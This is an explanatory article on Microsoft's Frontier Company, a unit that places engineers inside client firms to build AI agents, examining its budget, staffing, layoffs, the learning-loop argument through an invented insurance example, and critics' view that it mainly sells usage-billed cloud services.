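# Microsoft Frontier Company: the $2.5 billion unit that places AI engineers inside other businesses

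## What Microsoft announced in July 2026

Microsoft Frontier Company is a business unit of Microsoft, not a separate firm. It sends engineers and industry specialists to work inside other organizations, where they build AI systems and help run them. Microsoft announced the unit on July 2, 2026, with a stated investment of $2.5 billion and a staff of 6,000. Its intended customers already use AI and now want to show a return on their investment.

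### The basic terms

The simplest form of AI that companies buy from Microsoft and its rivals is an assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, which drafts text and answers questions when a worker asks. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that uses a company's data and tools to carry out tasks with several steps. It might read a supplier's invoice, check it against the purchase order and prepare the payment for a clerk to approve. Somebody has to set up the agent's access to the company's records and the limits on what it may do with them. Most companies start with a pilot, a small trial of a system before they decide whether to use it more widely.

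Suppliers charge for all this in two main ways. A seat licence is a fixed fee per user for a period, like the monthly fee for Microsoft 365 Copilot. Usage-based billing charges for the computing or AI work the customer consumes, either instead of seat fees or on top of them. The difference matters once a supplier's own engineers are building the customer's systems, because each task an agent runs brings the supplier more income under usage-based billing but not under a seat licence.

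A forward-deployed engineer is a supplier's engineer who works inside a customer's organization to build and run systems there. The phrase comes from the military, where forward-deployed forces are stationed close to where they may have to act. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, credits the data-analysis company Palantir with pioneering the practice about two decades ago. Estrada and Herrera (2026) note in *Microsoft’s next big bet isn’t on a model* that the US government has long relied on Palantir's software. They also quote Shan Sinha, a startup founder who used to work at Microsoft and Google. He compares the current rush to hire such engineers to the dot-com boom, when companies hired people to build websites for their customers. Sinha thinks the underlying technology exists, but nobody has yet fitted it to customers' problems.

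For most of the software industry's history, vendors did not want this low-margin work and left it to consultancies, according to Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft мобілізує 6000 працівників, що допоможе клієнтам впровадити штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian version of Bloomberg's report on the launch. The larger ones, such as Accenture and Capgemini, are known as systems integrators, and customers pay them to install and connect other companies' technology. Vendors changed their minds when they found that customers needed more help with AI than with earlier software. Amazon announced a similar $1 billion unit two days before Microsoft did, and OpenAI and Anthropic had set up similar ventures in May.

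### What the unit is to do, and who runs it

Judson Althoff, chief executive of Microsoft's commercial business, made the announcement. He runs the side of the company that sells to organizations and is responsible for sales, services, support, marketing and revenue growth, while Satya Nadella heads Microsoft as a whole. Althoff appointed Rodrigo Kede Lima president of Frontier Company. Kede Lima has 30 years in the industry and six at Microsoft, all as a sales leader in the Americas and Asia. His previous post was president of Microsoft Asia, Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft Puts $2.5B Into New ‘Frontier’ Division To Accelerate Enterprise AI* for the trade publication CRN.

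Althoff describes the work roughly as follows. A customer first gathers its own data, expertise and ways of making decisions on what he calls an intelligence platform, and builds AI systems there with whichever models suit the job. A second platform lets the customer monitor and secure those systems and compare what they cost with what they bring in. Frontier Company's staff work between the two platforms. They design a system with the customer, put it into service, measure the results and use them to adjust both the system and the business process around it. Microsoft's page for the unit sums up the approach as "No pilots. Scale from day one." Taken literally, that would mean building for wide use from the start, without a small trial first.

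Althoff insists that the unit goes beyond forward-deployed engineering, while its own page describes the service as building on that model. In a television interview on launch day, Bloomberg Technology's *Microsoft Shifts Strategy on Enterprise AI* (2026), he said the difference was that the unit combines AI engineers with people who know an industry and people who know how to change the way an organization works. He also expects customer projects to expose gaps in Microsoft's platform that its product teams can then fill. Forward-deployed engineering at other companies includes these elements too. Althoff's claim about size is easier to check. He promises the largest engineering organization of its kind in the industry, and 6,000 people is a large number for this sort of work, though that depends on who they are.

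In the same interview, Althoff named banking, retail, energy and life sciences as examples of his staff's experience, describing "folks that have been in banking for 20 years, in retail for 20 years." Accounts of the launch often present these as the industries the unit covers, but the written announcement lists no sectors. The customers Microsoft named at the launch match the four industries only partly. The London Stock Exchange Group and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk fit reasonably well, but Unilever makes consumer goods and Land O'Lakes is an agricultural cooperative. The unit's page adds the engineering group Siemens. It seems safer to read the four industries as areas where Microsoft has experienced people than as a limit on whom it will serve.

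The unit's 6,000 people can serve only a small share of Microsoft's customers. Althoff said it would rely on partners to reach the rest, including Accenture, Capgemini, EY, KPMG and PwC. Microsoft's partner network has more than 500,000 members, according to Millward. In the announcement, Microsoft also pledged not to use customers' data to train models in ways that help their competitors.

### Not a subsidiary, and not 6,000 engineers

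Frontier Company is a unit of Microsoft, not a subsidiary, which would be a separate legal entity under Microsoft's control. The word "company" misled some of the press. For example, MarketScale's *Microsoft launches Frontier Co. with $2.5B and 6,000 engineers* presents it as a new subsidiary. When GeekWire asked, a Microsoft spokesperson called it "a purpose-built company with its own leadership and financial accountability" but would not call it a separate legal entity. Mary Jo Foley, who has covered Microsoft for decades and now writes for Directions on Microsoft, a firm that advises Microsoft's customers, also reports that it is neither a spin-off nor a separate company in *Microsoft Launches Its Own Forward Deployed Engineering Unit, the ‘Frontier Company’* (2026).

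Frontier Company is part of Microsoft, and the $2.5 billion is what Microsoft says it will spend on the unit, whereas OpenAI's equivalent is a standalone entity that has received money from outside investors. "Financial accountability" presumably means that Kede Lima answers for a budget and for results inside Microsoft. It does not oblige Microsoft to publish separate accounts for the unit, and without them outsiders will find it hard to check how much Microsoft put in.

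A second error is to describe all 6,000 staff as engineers. Fortune (2026) wrote of "6,000 forward-deployed engineers". The Next Web's *Microsoft launches a $2.5 billion AI deployment business with 6,000 engineers* (2026) makes the same mistake in its headline, but its text correctly refers to 6,000 "industry and engineering experts". Microsoft's spokesperson described them as "industry, engineering and AI professionals", and Foley reports that Microsoft says the unit will have 6,000 engineers and salespeople.

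Microsoft's announcement did not break down the 6,000 people by role, so the number who will write software at customers' sites is unknown. It could be most of them or well under half. The number matters for comparing the unit with rivals and for judging what a customer gets. An industry specialist with 20 years in banking may be more useful to a bank than another programmer, and Althoff's argument depends on this, but a salesperson who joins the project team does a different job from either.

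### How much of it existed before

The company and its sceptics agree that most of the unit's staff already worked at Microsoft. A Microsoft spokesperson told GeekWire that the unit draws "primarily from Microsoft's existing engineering and forward-deployed teams" and will grow through internal moves and outside hiring.

They agree less on which teams are involved. Foley's sources told her that Frontier Company looks like a makeover of two existing groups in particular: the consulting arm long known as Microsoft Consulting Services, and the Cloud Solution Architects program, whose members advise customers on how to set up Microsoft's cloud services. GeekWire also points to the consulting arm, which has thousands of consultants and engineers who already build and deploy technology inside customer organizations. GeekWire calls it Industry Solutions Delivery, while Foley gives a slightly different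 current name. Microsoft has not confirmed this account, and at the launch it had not explained what would happen to its existing consulting units. Foley's wording is cautious, and her sources are anonymous. Still, it is hard to see where else in Microsoft the unit could find several thousand people who have worked at customers' sites.

Microsoft had also used this method before the launch. Over the previous year, it had been setting up forward-deployed engineering teams with partners, including a dedicated practice with Accenture and a five-year, $1 billion alliance with EY. An older program, FastTrack, helps customers roll out Microsoft software. The projects that Althoff presented as the unit's early results, such as an AI search tool for the London Stock Exchange Group, must predate the unit. GeekWire concluded that Frontier Company is "less a new company than a new push" behind work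 Microsoft was already doing.

That seems right, but a reorganization can still matter. Consultants, cloud architects and field engineers who used to work in different groups now have one president and one budget. A customer might notice the difference if, for example, it no longer has to deal with three Microsoft teams that have three sets of targets. Whether that happens depends on how the unit is managed, which could not be known at launch.

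Only new hiring is certain to add capacity. Althoff told Bloomberg Technology that Microsoft would "hire a ton of world class AI engineers," but he gave no number or date. Hiring may also be limited. An AI-compiled profile of Althoff, on the website that hosts the interview transcript, says Microsoft has committed to its board to keep revenue growing at the current rate for three years without increasing headcount. If the profile is correct, each outside hire for Frontier Company implies a departure or an unfilled post elsewhere in Microsoft.

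### What $2.5 billion could mean

Microsoft declined to tell GeekWire whether the $2.5 billion is new spending or comes from existing budgets, or over what period it will spend the money. Foley also found it unclear whether the funds were new or recommitted consulting money. Althoff gave no spending period in his announcement or on television. The figure is hard to interpret without one, but some arithmetic narrows the possibilities.

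Divided among 6,000 people, $2.5 billion is about $417,000 each, or about $139,000 a year over three years. If an average employee costs Microsoft $250,000 a year in salary, stock, benefits, travel and overheads, the 6,000 cost $1.5 billion a year. The $250,000 is an illustrative assumption, not a Microsoft figure, and the real average may be lower because the unit works worldwide.

| If Microsoft spends the money over | Spending per year | Per person per year | Share of an assumed $1.5 billion yearly staff cost |
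|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $2.5 billion | $417,000 | 167% |
| 2 years | $1.25 billion | $208,000 | 83% |
| 3 years | $833 million | $139,000 | 56% |
| 5 years | $500 million | $83,000 | 33% |

If the $2.5 billion covers one year, it would pay all the present staff and leave about $1 billion. Microsoft would have to spend the rest on something else, such as recruitment, computing or free work for customers. This reading leaves the most room for a real expansion, but the first $1.5 billion could simply be salaries that Microsoft was paying anyway.

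Over three years, the unit's 6,000 staff would cost $4.5 billion, so $2.5 billion could not be its whole cost, and the gap would widen over a longer period. The $2.5 billion might come on top of salaries in existing budgets, in which case all of it might be new money. It might instead be the cost that remains after customers' fees have covered part of the total. Or Microsoft may have counted only some of the staff, or only some of what they cost.

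Knowing the period would help, but Microsoft would also have to disclose what it spent on the same people the year before to show how much of the money is new. At the same assumed cost per person, $2.5 billion would pay for about 3,300 additional staff for three years, but Microsoft has announced no hiring target. Most of the staff were already there, and the company did not call the money new when a reporter asked. It is therefore safer to treat $2.5 billion as the size of a budget than as an increase in spending.

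Either way, the sum is significant for Microsoft's services business but small for the company as a whole. Revenue from enterprise and partner services was about $2.1 billion in the March quarter, up about 2.5% on a year earlier, according to Quartz (2026). At that rate, the business brings in about $8.4 billion a year, so the investment would equal about 30% of annual services revenue if Microsoft spent it in one year, or about 10% a year if it took three. Quartz also reports that Microsoft's capital expenditure, which AI has driven up, was $38 billion in the most recent quarter, or about $2.5 billion every six days.

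### The job cuts of July 6

Four days after the launch, Microsoft announced that it was eliminating about 4,800 jobs, or 2.1% of its workforce. Amy Coleman, the company's chief people officer, told employees in a memo that most of the cuts were in the commercial business and the Xbox gaming division (full text in Coleman, *The latest in our company transformation*). Foley narrows the former to commercial sales. Press figures for Xbox differ because they cover different periods. The Associated Press' *Microsoft cuts 4,800 jobs, including many at Xbox* (2026) reports that the July 6 layoffs included 1,600 Xbox workers, with more to follow. The German broadcaster DW reported about 3,200 gaming jobs cut over Microsoft's fiscal year, which runs from July to June. If the Associated Press has the split right, about 3,200 of the July cuts were outside Xbox, and the match with DW's gaming figure is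 a coincidence.

Foley reports that Microsoft had offered voluntary retirement to about 8,750 other employees in the United States, and 30%, or roughly 2,600, accepted. Coleman added that the company had moved more than 4,000 employees into new roles over the past year, including 500 that month. She did not say how many, if any, went to Frontier Company.

Coleman's memo partly supports the idea that Microsoft dismissed salespeople to pay for engineers. She wrote that the changes in the commercial business "build on last week's Frontier Company announcement," so the company treats the new unit and the commercial cuts as parts of the same reorganization. GeekWire had reported on launch day that the cuts would likely include some consulting roles, and Foley's sources say much of the new unit comes from consulting. Some consultants may therefore have moved into Frontier Company while colleagues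 lost their jobs.

Neither Coleman nor Althoff said that savings from the cuts would fund the unit, and no report traces money from one to the other. The Xbox division's poor margins, which its chief executive described in a memo to staff, offer a separate explanation for the cuts there. Both announcements came in the first week of Microsoft's fiscal year, a natural time to change budgets and reporting lines, so their timing is weak evidence of a link. Coleman told employees that AI was not replacing the eliminated roles, but said it was automating some of the tasks they do every day.

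On October 26, Microsoft announced another voluntary buyout program, with about 60,000 eligible employees, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft offers voluntary buyouts to 60,000 employees*. That is nearly seven times as many people as the earlier retirement offer covered, and more than a quarter of the workforce, which Foley put at 220,000 in July.

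## Microsoft's case: companies need help turning AI into results

Nadella and Althoff explained the thinking behind Frontier Company in essays, blog posts and a call with investors over about six weeks in the summer of 2026. Althoff started from three questions that he says customers keep asking him, which he listed on June 16 in Microsoft's *Achieving success with AI* (2026): whether AI will strengthen what makes their company distinctive or pass it to the supplier, whether they can trust AI to produce a lasting return, and how they can control the cost. His answer was two platforms, one for building AI systems and one for monitoring them, which Frontier Company's staff now work with.

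*Microsoft's Frontier push aims to turn AI spending into measurable returns* (Estrada, 2026) describes Microsoft as underwriting the "last mile" of AI implementation, where many corporate projects have stalled. In *Microsoft's $2.5bn Frontier Company bodes well for SA AI adoption* (Tredger, 2026), Ravi Bhat, Microsoft's commercial solutions and AI officer in South Africa, presents the unit as a move from supplying technology to working with customers on business results.

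### The argument as premises

In its strongest form, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Any company can buy capable AI models, and for most business tasks several different models will do. (Empirical.)
2. A company therefore gets no lasting advantage from the model it buys, because its competitors can buy the same one. Its advantage lies in its own data, its ways of working and its employees' judgment. (Mostly reasoning, but how much this knowledge improves an AI system is an empirical question.)
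3. Many companies have bought AI without getting a measurable return, mainly because nobody has connected it to their knowledge and their daily work. (Empirical, and really two claims: that returns are poor, and that poor deployment is the main cause.)
4. Making that connection takes engineers and people who know the industry, and most companies have too few of them. (Empirical.)
5. Once connected, a system keeps getting better if someone measures its results and corrects it, and the improvements build on each other. (Empirical.)
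6. Microsoft can supply the people and the platform for less than the results are worth, without taking the customer's know-how for itself. (Empirical.)

If all six hold, a company that has spent heavily on AI and has little to show for it should let Microsoft's engineers in.

Althoff's opening premise is that "models are commoditizing." Microsoft's own results support this only in part. On the company's July 29 earnings call (Microsoft, 2026), Nadella told investors that a cheap Microsoft model matches OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks in Excel. He also said that a small model handles 90% of the tasks in one security product, while the other 10% still go to a frontier model, one of the most capable available. A customer whose most valuable work falls in that 10% should still care which model it uses. The broader argument mostly holds, though, because a frontier model gives no company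 a lasting advantage as long as competitors can buy it too, even if no cheaper model can replace it.

The claim that companies need outside engineers looks weaker, partly because of evidence from Microsoft itself. Althoff's review of Microsoft's fiscal 2026 describes how Banco Popular Dominicano, a bank in the Dominican Republic, built agents to supervise its operational risks. The bank went from monitoring about 40% of those risks to all of them, and cut manual effort by 70%. Althoff credits low-code tools, which let people build software with little programming, and the business teams who used them. Microsoft likewise tells business leaders that the people closest to a problem are often closest to the solution.

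Althoff could reply that a risk team can build an agent for its own work, but not one that crosses several departments, because that takes access to other teams' systems, security approval and changes to other people's jobs. Microsoft also advises executives to redesign whole workflows and to treat AI as a management matter rather than an IT rollout. Jens Hilmer, who heads business operations at the insurer HDI Global, gave a similar account at a Microsoft event. According to Technology Record's *Microsoft launches Cloud and AI Frontier Week*, he said that HDI built shared technical and governance foundations early, which let it move from isolated pilots to AI in underwriting, claims and customer service. His account is good evidence for laying such foundations but weaker evidence for hiring Microsoft to do it, since a company could also use its own staff or a consultancy.

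Microsoft has an interest in this argument. On the July call, its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that products that earn customers a return "will result in durable long-term growth for Microsoft and our shareholders."

### The learning loop, step by step

The claim that systems improve with use depends on what Microsoft calls a learning loop, in which people improve a system by feeding its results and users' corrections back into it. Nadella also calls this a "hill climbing machine". In computing, hill climbing means making a small change, keeping it if the score improves, and repeating. Althoff says a company must build, observe and tune its agents against the results it wants. Microsoft describes a similar process in the four stages of Frontier Company's work: identify, build, scale, and operate and optimize.

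This example and its numbers are invented. An insurer settles 10,000 claims a month for water damage in homes. A claims handler who costs $40 an hour spends 36 minutes on each claim, so each claim costs $24 in labor. The insurer brings in engineers to build an agent.

1. Choose a business measure. The insurer picks the full cost of settling a claim correctly, which includes the time handlers spend redoing mistakes. It could simply count the claims the agent processes, but that number could be high even if the agent saved nothing. Microsoft gives engineers similar advice, which is to reduce the cost of a successful outcome and not just the amount of computing.

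2. Connect data and tools. The engineers give the agent access to policies, claim forms, photographs and repair estimates. They allow it to draft a payment but not to send one. They also write down what each field in the insurer's records means, because, as Althoff points out, agents waste a lot of computing when they have to work this out from raw data.

3. Build the agent. It checks whether the policy covers the damage, compares the repair estimate with usual prices and proposes a payment. A handler then spends nine minutes checking the proposal, at a cost of $6. If it is wrong, the handler redoes the claim, which takes 45 minutes and costs another $30. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that handlers catch every mistake.

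4. Test it against set criteria. Before anyone sees a result, the insurer decides that it will accept at most 8% wrong proposals. The engineers run the agent on 500 old claims for which they already know the right answer. It gets 30 wrong, or 6%, and passes. Nadella calls tests of this kind "private evals", because a company builds them from its own work instead of relying on public benchmarks.

5. Put it to work. In the first month the agent gets 1,200 of the 10,000 claims wrong. That is 12%, twice the rate in the test, because the old claims came from unusually tidy files. Computing costs $2 a claim, checking costs $6, and redoing the wrong ones adds an average of $3.60, for a total of $11.60. The insurer has cut its costs by more than half, but the error rate is above its limit.

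6. Collect corrections and results. Handlers note why they changed each proposal, and two causes explain 700 of the 1,200 mistakes. Two repair firms habitually list their drying equipment twice on estimates, which experienced handlers knew but had never written down. Older policies also carry a higher excess, the part of a loss that the customer pays, and the agent had no access to the database that holds it. The other 500 mistakes follow no clear pattern.

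7. Revise. The engineers add a check for duplicate equipment, connect the old database and put the corrected claims into the test set. They run the test again before they release the new version. The following month, the error rate is 5%. Computing also gets cheaper, because an agent that takes a wrong turn uses up computing as it tries to recover.

| Per claim | Handlers alone | Agent before the revision | Agent after the revision |
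|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | n/a | 12% | 5% |
| Computing | $0 | $2.00 | $1.60 |
| Handler's main work or checking | $24.00 | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| Redoing wrong proposals | n/a | $3.60 | $1.50 |
| Total | $24.00 | $11.60 | $9.10 |

The revision saves $2.50 a claim, or $25,000 a month. If the engineers' time cost $40,000, the insurer would recover the money in less than two months. The strongest argument for keeping engineers on after launch is that they could learn most of what they needed to know only once the agent was handling real claims.

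Nadella also says that the gains compound, because each improved workflow produces better material for the next improvement. The example suggests that they don't always. If a second revision cut the error rate from 5% to 3%, it would save only 60 cents a claim, or $6,000 a month, and at the same price it would take nearly seven months to pay for itself. Engineers usually fix the common mistakes first, so the gains from fixing a single agent's mistakes tend to shrink. The insurer could save much more by checking only some of the claims, but then a few wrong payments would get through.

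Compounding seems more plausible across several agents. If the insurer next built an agent for storm damage, it could reuse the database connections, many of the tests and some of the rules, so the second agent should cost less than the first. A customer could check this by comparing what its first, third and tenth agents cost to build and how quickly each met its target.

In the example, the insurer's improvement comes entirely from the rules, data and tests around the AI model, which is never retrained. Nadella also wants companies to train models privately on records of their own work, using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. This takes more data and more specialized staff. He gives little guidance on how a small company would manage it, which is arguably a reason to hire outside engineers.

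### Human capital and token capital

Nadella uses the terms "human capital" and "token capital" for the two things the insurer is building up. He defined them in a June 14 essay, most of which appears in Climateer Invest's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella* (2026). Human capital is the knowledge, judgment, relationships, ingenuity and pattern recognition of a company's people. Token capital is the AI capability that the company builds and owns. It is named after tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, and suppliers often charge by the token.

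In the insurance example, a handler's knowledge that two repair firms list their equipment twice is human capital. When the engineers turn it into an automatic check, it becomes part of the insurer's token capital, along with the tests and the record of past corrections. A rented AI model does not count as token capital. Nadella's test of ownership is whether a company can replace a general-purpose model without losing the "company veteran" expertise in the system around it. The insurer would pass if it could switch to another supplier's model and keep its error rate near 5%.

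Nadella returned to the subject on July 12, ten days after the launch, in an essay titled "The Reverse Information Paradox". PPC Land's *Nadella says using AI models forces firms to leak their own know-how* quotes it at length. The title refers to a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. A buyer cannot judge what information is worth before seeing it, but after seeing it no longer needs to pay for it. Nadella argues that AI puts the buyer at risk instead of the seller, because a company has to reveal what it knows to get good results from a model, in addition to paying for it.

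According to Nadella, the know-how leaks out through the prompts people write, the tools their agents use and, above all, the corrections people make. The 1,200 corrections that the insurer's handlers made in a month reveal a lot about how experienced handlers judge a claim. Nadella proposes a "trust boundary" that nothing crosses without the company's consent. Inside it, the company would keep its data, tests, records and any models it has trained, so that human and token capital can grow together. He recommends that companies own their tests and records, train models privately, stay able to change models, and match each task to a model that does it at a reasonable cost. He expects the value of their AI investments to compound if they do all this.

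Nolan (2026), in *Big Tech’s top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*, reports that several other executives and venture capitalists voiced similar worries in the weeks before mid-July. Fast Company Middle East's *Satya Nadella is asking the right AI question* also supports Nadella's focus on the learning loop, but notes that the idea is older than his terms for it. PPC Land points out that he cites no measurement of how much value companies lose this way, and that his essay names no Microsoft product or contract term that would create the boundary. The leak is plausible, but its size is still unknown. Any leak also depends on what a supplier's contracts allow it to do with customers' data.

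Nadella's claim that human capital "only becomes more valuable" as token capital grows is harder to accept as it stands. The invented insurer needed 6,000 hours of handlers' time a month when handlers did all the work, and it needs 1,875 after the revision. A handler who can spot the next odd pattern in repair estimates may well be worth more than before, but the insurer needs less than a third as much handling time. So the company's human capital could become more valuable while many of the people who supplied it lose their jobs.

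In the June essay, Nadella compares the danger of a few AI systems absorbing everyone's expertise to the outsourcing that hollowed out industrial economies. He applies the comparison to companies that lose their knowledge to AI suppliers. He does not discuss employees whose knowledge passes into a system their employer owns, though the comparison would apply just as well to them.

### "No pilots. Scale from day one"

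Frontier Company's slogan was still on its web page in November 2026. Foley connects the slogan to a wider effort by Microsoft officials to move customers from evaluation to full deployment. Microsoft explains its objection to pilots most clearly in its advice on managing AI costs, *The economics of agent optimization*. According to that advice, the most successful teams stopped running "a string of one-off pilots" and began to manage AI as an investment, setting a budget for every agent and continuing to improve it once it is running.

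The best reason for the slogan is that a pilot can succeed without showing how well the AI will do the real job. Quartz says AI tools that impress in controlled settings often stall when they meet a company's own data, old workflows and institutional inertia. In the insurance example, the agent got 6% of the claims wrong in testing and 12% in real work. A pilot that used the same tidy files would have missed the problem, however long it ran. Pilots also tend to postpone difficult steps such as getting security approval and changing people's jobs, so a company may end up with a successful demonstration that it can't use more widely.

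But this argument applies only to artificial pilots, and a small pilot can use real work. If the insurer had tried the agent on 500 real claims as they came in, it would have expected about 60 mistakes, enough to reveal both main causes. Instead, it started with all 10,000 claims and got 1,200 mistakes. Handlers caught them in the example, but a less careful process might have paid out on some of them. A small trial on live work is usually the cheapest way to find out that a project will fail, and a company that skips it may find out only after paying for the whole system.

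The trial's value depends on the risk of failure and the cost of delay. Suppose the insurer's full system costs $600,000 to build, and a three-month trial costs $60,000 and always predicts correctly whether the system will work. If the system would have failed, the trial saves the insurer $600,000. If it would have worked, the insurer loses three months of savings, or $372,000 at the first month's rate. The trial therefore pays off only if the chance of failure is above about 44%. A one-month trial at the same price would pay off above about 25%.

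So Microsoft has a point about long pilots. In the example, a three-month trial of a project that will probably succeed costs more than it saves. But if failure also cost the insurer $600,000 in wrong payments and lost customers, the trial would be worth running at any chance of failure above about 27%. A trial can be useful even if it doesn't predict perfectly, and it can also show the engineers what to fix, a benefit the calculation leaves out.

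Some of Microsoft's own customers do not follow the slogan and tried Copilot on part of their staff before extending it to the rest. In the same review of fiscal 2026, Althoff praises NHS England, which runs the health service in England, for rolling out Microsoft 365 Copilot to more than 500,000 staff after a trial with 30,000 workers in 90 organizations. EY gave Copilot to 150,000 employees and saw a 15% productivity gain before it expanded to more than 400,000. Microsoft did much the same with Frontier Company, which followed a year of what Nadella called "testing this model".

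The unit's four stages also put scaling third, after identifying and building. Read charitably, the slogan means that engineers should design a system for wide use from the start and connect it to real data, with someone responsible for what happens after the trial. A customer can still limit the first month to one office or one type of claim, and would have good reason to worry if a Frontier Company team refused.

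### What goes beyond forward-deployed engineering

Althoff's written announcement lists continuous improvement among the things that set the unit apart, along with the industry knowledge and help with organizational change that he stressed on television. Microsoft calls this help "change management," and in the insurance example it would include deciding what handlers do with the time the agent saves.

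The people closest to the projects often call the staff by the older name, "forward-deployed engineers" or "FDEs". By November, Microsoft had dropped the line about building on forward-deployed engineering from the unit's web page, but the page quoted customers from McKesson, Northern Trust and the London Stock Exchange Group who all used one of those terms. Nadella also spoke of "our FDE teams" on the July call. The unit seems to practise forward-deployed engineering with a broader mix of staff, which could still be an improvement.

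Industry knowledge is the easiest of the three for a customer to check. An insurer can ask who will be on its team and how many of them have worked in claims. Outsiders would need a breakdown of staff, which Microsoft's announcement left out.

Customers can check whether they are getting continuous improvement. A contract should show how long the engineers will stay after launch and who pays for revisions. If the insurer's error rate was 5% after the first revision, the insurer can measure it again a year later, when repair prices and policy terms have changed, to see whether it has fallen or risen. The result depends partly on the customer's own staff, so a good one would not prove that Microsoft's engineers caused it. But if nobody has revised the system since launch, the promise of continuous improvement has failed.

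Change management is harder to judge. A customer can see whether the team trained its staff and redesigned their work, but it cannot easily tell how much this contributed to the results. The best test would compare similar offices that use the same agent, where only some get help reorganizing their work. Neither Althoff's announcement nor Nadella's remarks to investors include such a comparison.

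Microsoft also calls the unit "outcome-driven" and promises to begin with the result a customer wants. This promise would mean most if Microsoft's fee depended on the result. For the insurer, Microsoft might earn its full fee only if the cost per claim fell below $12 and stayed there for a year. Neither the announcement nor the unit's web page includes such terms, so a customer who wants them will have to negotiate them.

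## The critics' case: engineers as a way to sell metered services

Althoff presents Frontier Company as a way for customers to earn a return on AI. Lane Shelton, who directs advisory services at Directions on Microsoft, thinks it is mainly a way for Microsoft to sell more cloud computing. "Free deployment is the customer acquisition cost and the consumption meters are the payback," Shelton told Foley.

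Shelton sees the engineers' work as a customer acquisition cost, which is money a seller spends to win a customer, such as a salesperson's commission, and expects to earn back from later sales. In Shelton's account, the engineers build AI systems that run on Microsoft's cloud, every task those systems perform adds to the customer's bill, and the bills repay Microsoft for the engineers over time. Foley likewise thinks Microsoft cares less about consulting income than about getting customers to commit to its metered AI services.

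Shelton cites Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, as a precedent. Microsoft helped customers move software from their own servers to Azure, then charged them for the computing they used there. Shelton says this worked out very well for the company. Azure revenue reached $101.9 billion in fiscal 2026, up from $72.6 billion the year before, according to Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2026). This growth fits Shelton's account but doesn't show how much Microsoft's help with moving contributed, since many customers would have moved anyway and AI companies now rent a lot of Azure's capacity.

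AI is also a riskier investment than those moves were. A company that moves its payroll system to Azure already knows it will need that system every month. An AI agent may not be worth keeping, and a good engineer will try to make it use less computing.

The hypothetical insurer from the learning-loop example shows how this could affect Microsoft. After the engineers' revision, the insurer's AI agent uses $1.60 of computing per claim, or $192,000 a year for 10,000 claims a month. If Microsoft received all of that and kept 65% as gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of providing the service), it would earn about $125,000 a year. If it had built the $600,000 system for free, it would need nearly five years to recover the cost. The revision also cut the computing bill by $4,000 a month, which helped the customer but reduced Microsoft's income.

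Microsoft could still make money if the insurer later used agents for storm damage, fraud checks and customer service. With five agents of the same size, four of them built at the insurer's expense, Microsoft would recover the $600,000 in about a year. Shelton's model therefore depends on customers expanding well beyond the first project, which they are unlikely to do if it fails. This gives Microsoft an incentive to make the first system work, but much less reason to tell a customer that a simpler tool would do the job or that a competitor's cloud would cost less. Shelton also warns that embedded engineers build a customer's systems around Microsoft's product plans.

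### No published price

Shelton calls the deployment help free, but Microsoft has not confirmed this, and its launch announcement gave no price. O'Connor (2026), who runs a consultancy that sells fixed-fee alternatives, wrote the day after the launch that Microsoft had published no pricing and that he expected projects to require large corporate budgets.

Microsoft's sales material suggests that at least some customers get help with the cost. *Introducing Frontier Accelerate*, a page for its sales partners, describes a package of customer benefits for fiscal 2027 that includes forward-deployed engineers, FastTrack and other technical help. The package separately offers funding for projects "from planning to production". The page doesn't say that the engineers are free. Microsoft may charge some customers in full and subsidize others, perhaps in return for a commitment to spend more on its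 cloud.

Another clue is in Microsoft's accounts, where the revenue line that includes consulting is growing much more slowly than cloud revenue. Microsoft renamed that line "Frontier and support services" in September without changing what it contains. According to Microsoft's annual report, it includes support contracts, the Industry Solutions consulting business, the partner network and training. In the quarter that ended on September 30, the line's revenue grew by 4%, or about $80 million, and Hood attributed the growth to support, according to Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Cloud revenue rose 30% to $63.9 billion in the same quarter, as Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* shows. For the following quarter, Hood again expected the services line to grow in the low to mid single digits.

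So Frontier Company had not produced a visible surge in fees. This would be expected if Shelton is right, but there are other explanations. Many of the unit's staff were already consultants, so Microsoft may have kept charging for their work as before. The quarter was also the unit's first, when many projects would barely have started.

### From seat licences to seats plus usage

For Copilot, Shelton's argument depends on Microsoft's addition of usage-based billing to seat licences in 2026. With seat licences alone, engineers who increased Copilot use might help Microsoft sell or renew licences, but they would make each existing seat less profitable, because Microsoft's computing costs rise with every task.

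GitHub, Microsoft's platform for software developers, had this problem. Growing use of its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, reduced margins until Microsoft introduced usage-based billing on June 1. Microsoft told investors in July that margins then improved during the quarter. Foley (2026) had already reported in April, in *Microsoft’s Q3 FY26 Take-Aways*, that Nadella said any Microsoft business that charged per user would become "a per-user and usage business."

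Microsoft next launched Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out office tasks such as building spreadsheets and sending emails, on June 16. Dawn's *Microsoft launches AI agent with pay-as-you-go pricing* (2026) described the billing as Microsoft's first change in two decades to how it charges for software. Customers need a paid Copilot subscription and also pay for the computing that each task uses. Nadella said that Microsoft added the usage charges in July and that thousands of customers were paying them by the end of the month.

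Smaller businesses followed on December 1, when usage-based billing became the default for eligible services under Copilot Business, a licence for organizations with up to 300 seats. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that Microsoft would set a monthly limit of 4,000 credits per user, which customers' resellers could change or set to zero. If a credit cost one cent, a company with 300 users could run up $12,000 a month before reaching the limit. Few companies this size are likely to get a Frontier Company team, but the default shows how widely Microsoft wants to use this kind of billing.

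Seat licences are still growing. Microsoft had 15 million paid Microsoft 365 Copilot seats in January, 20 million in April and more than 30 million in July, but it gave no new figure in October. The list price is $30 per user per month, though Foley reported in April that many customers were getting discounts of 20% to 40%, which would lower it to between $18 and $24. Thirty million seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year at list price, or between $6.5 billion and $8.6 billion if every customer got a discount in that range.

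Usage charges let Microsoft earn more from customers who have negotiated a low seat price. They may also come out of a different budget. Nadella told investors in October that IT departments typically pay for subscriptions, while business departments pay for the use of agents that do more valuable work. An insurer's claims department, for instance, might pay for an agent from what it saves on handling claims.

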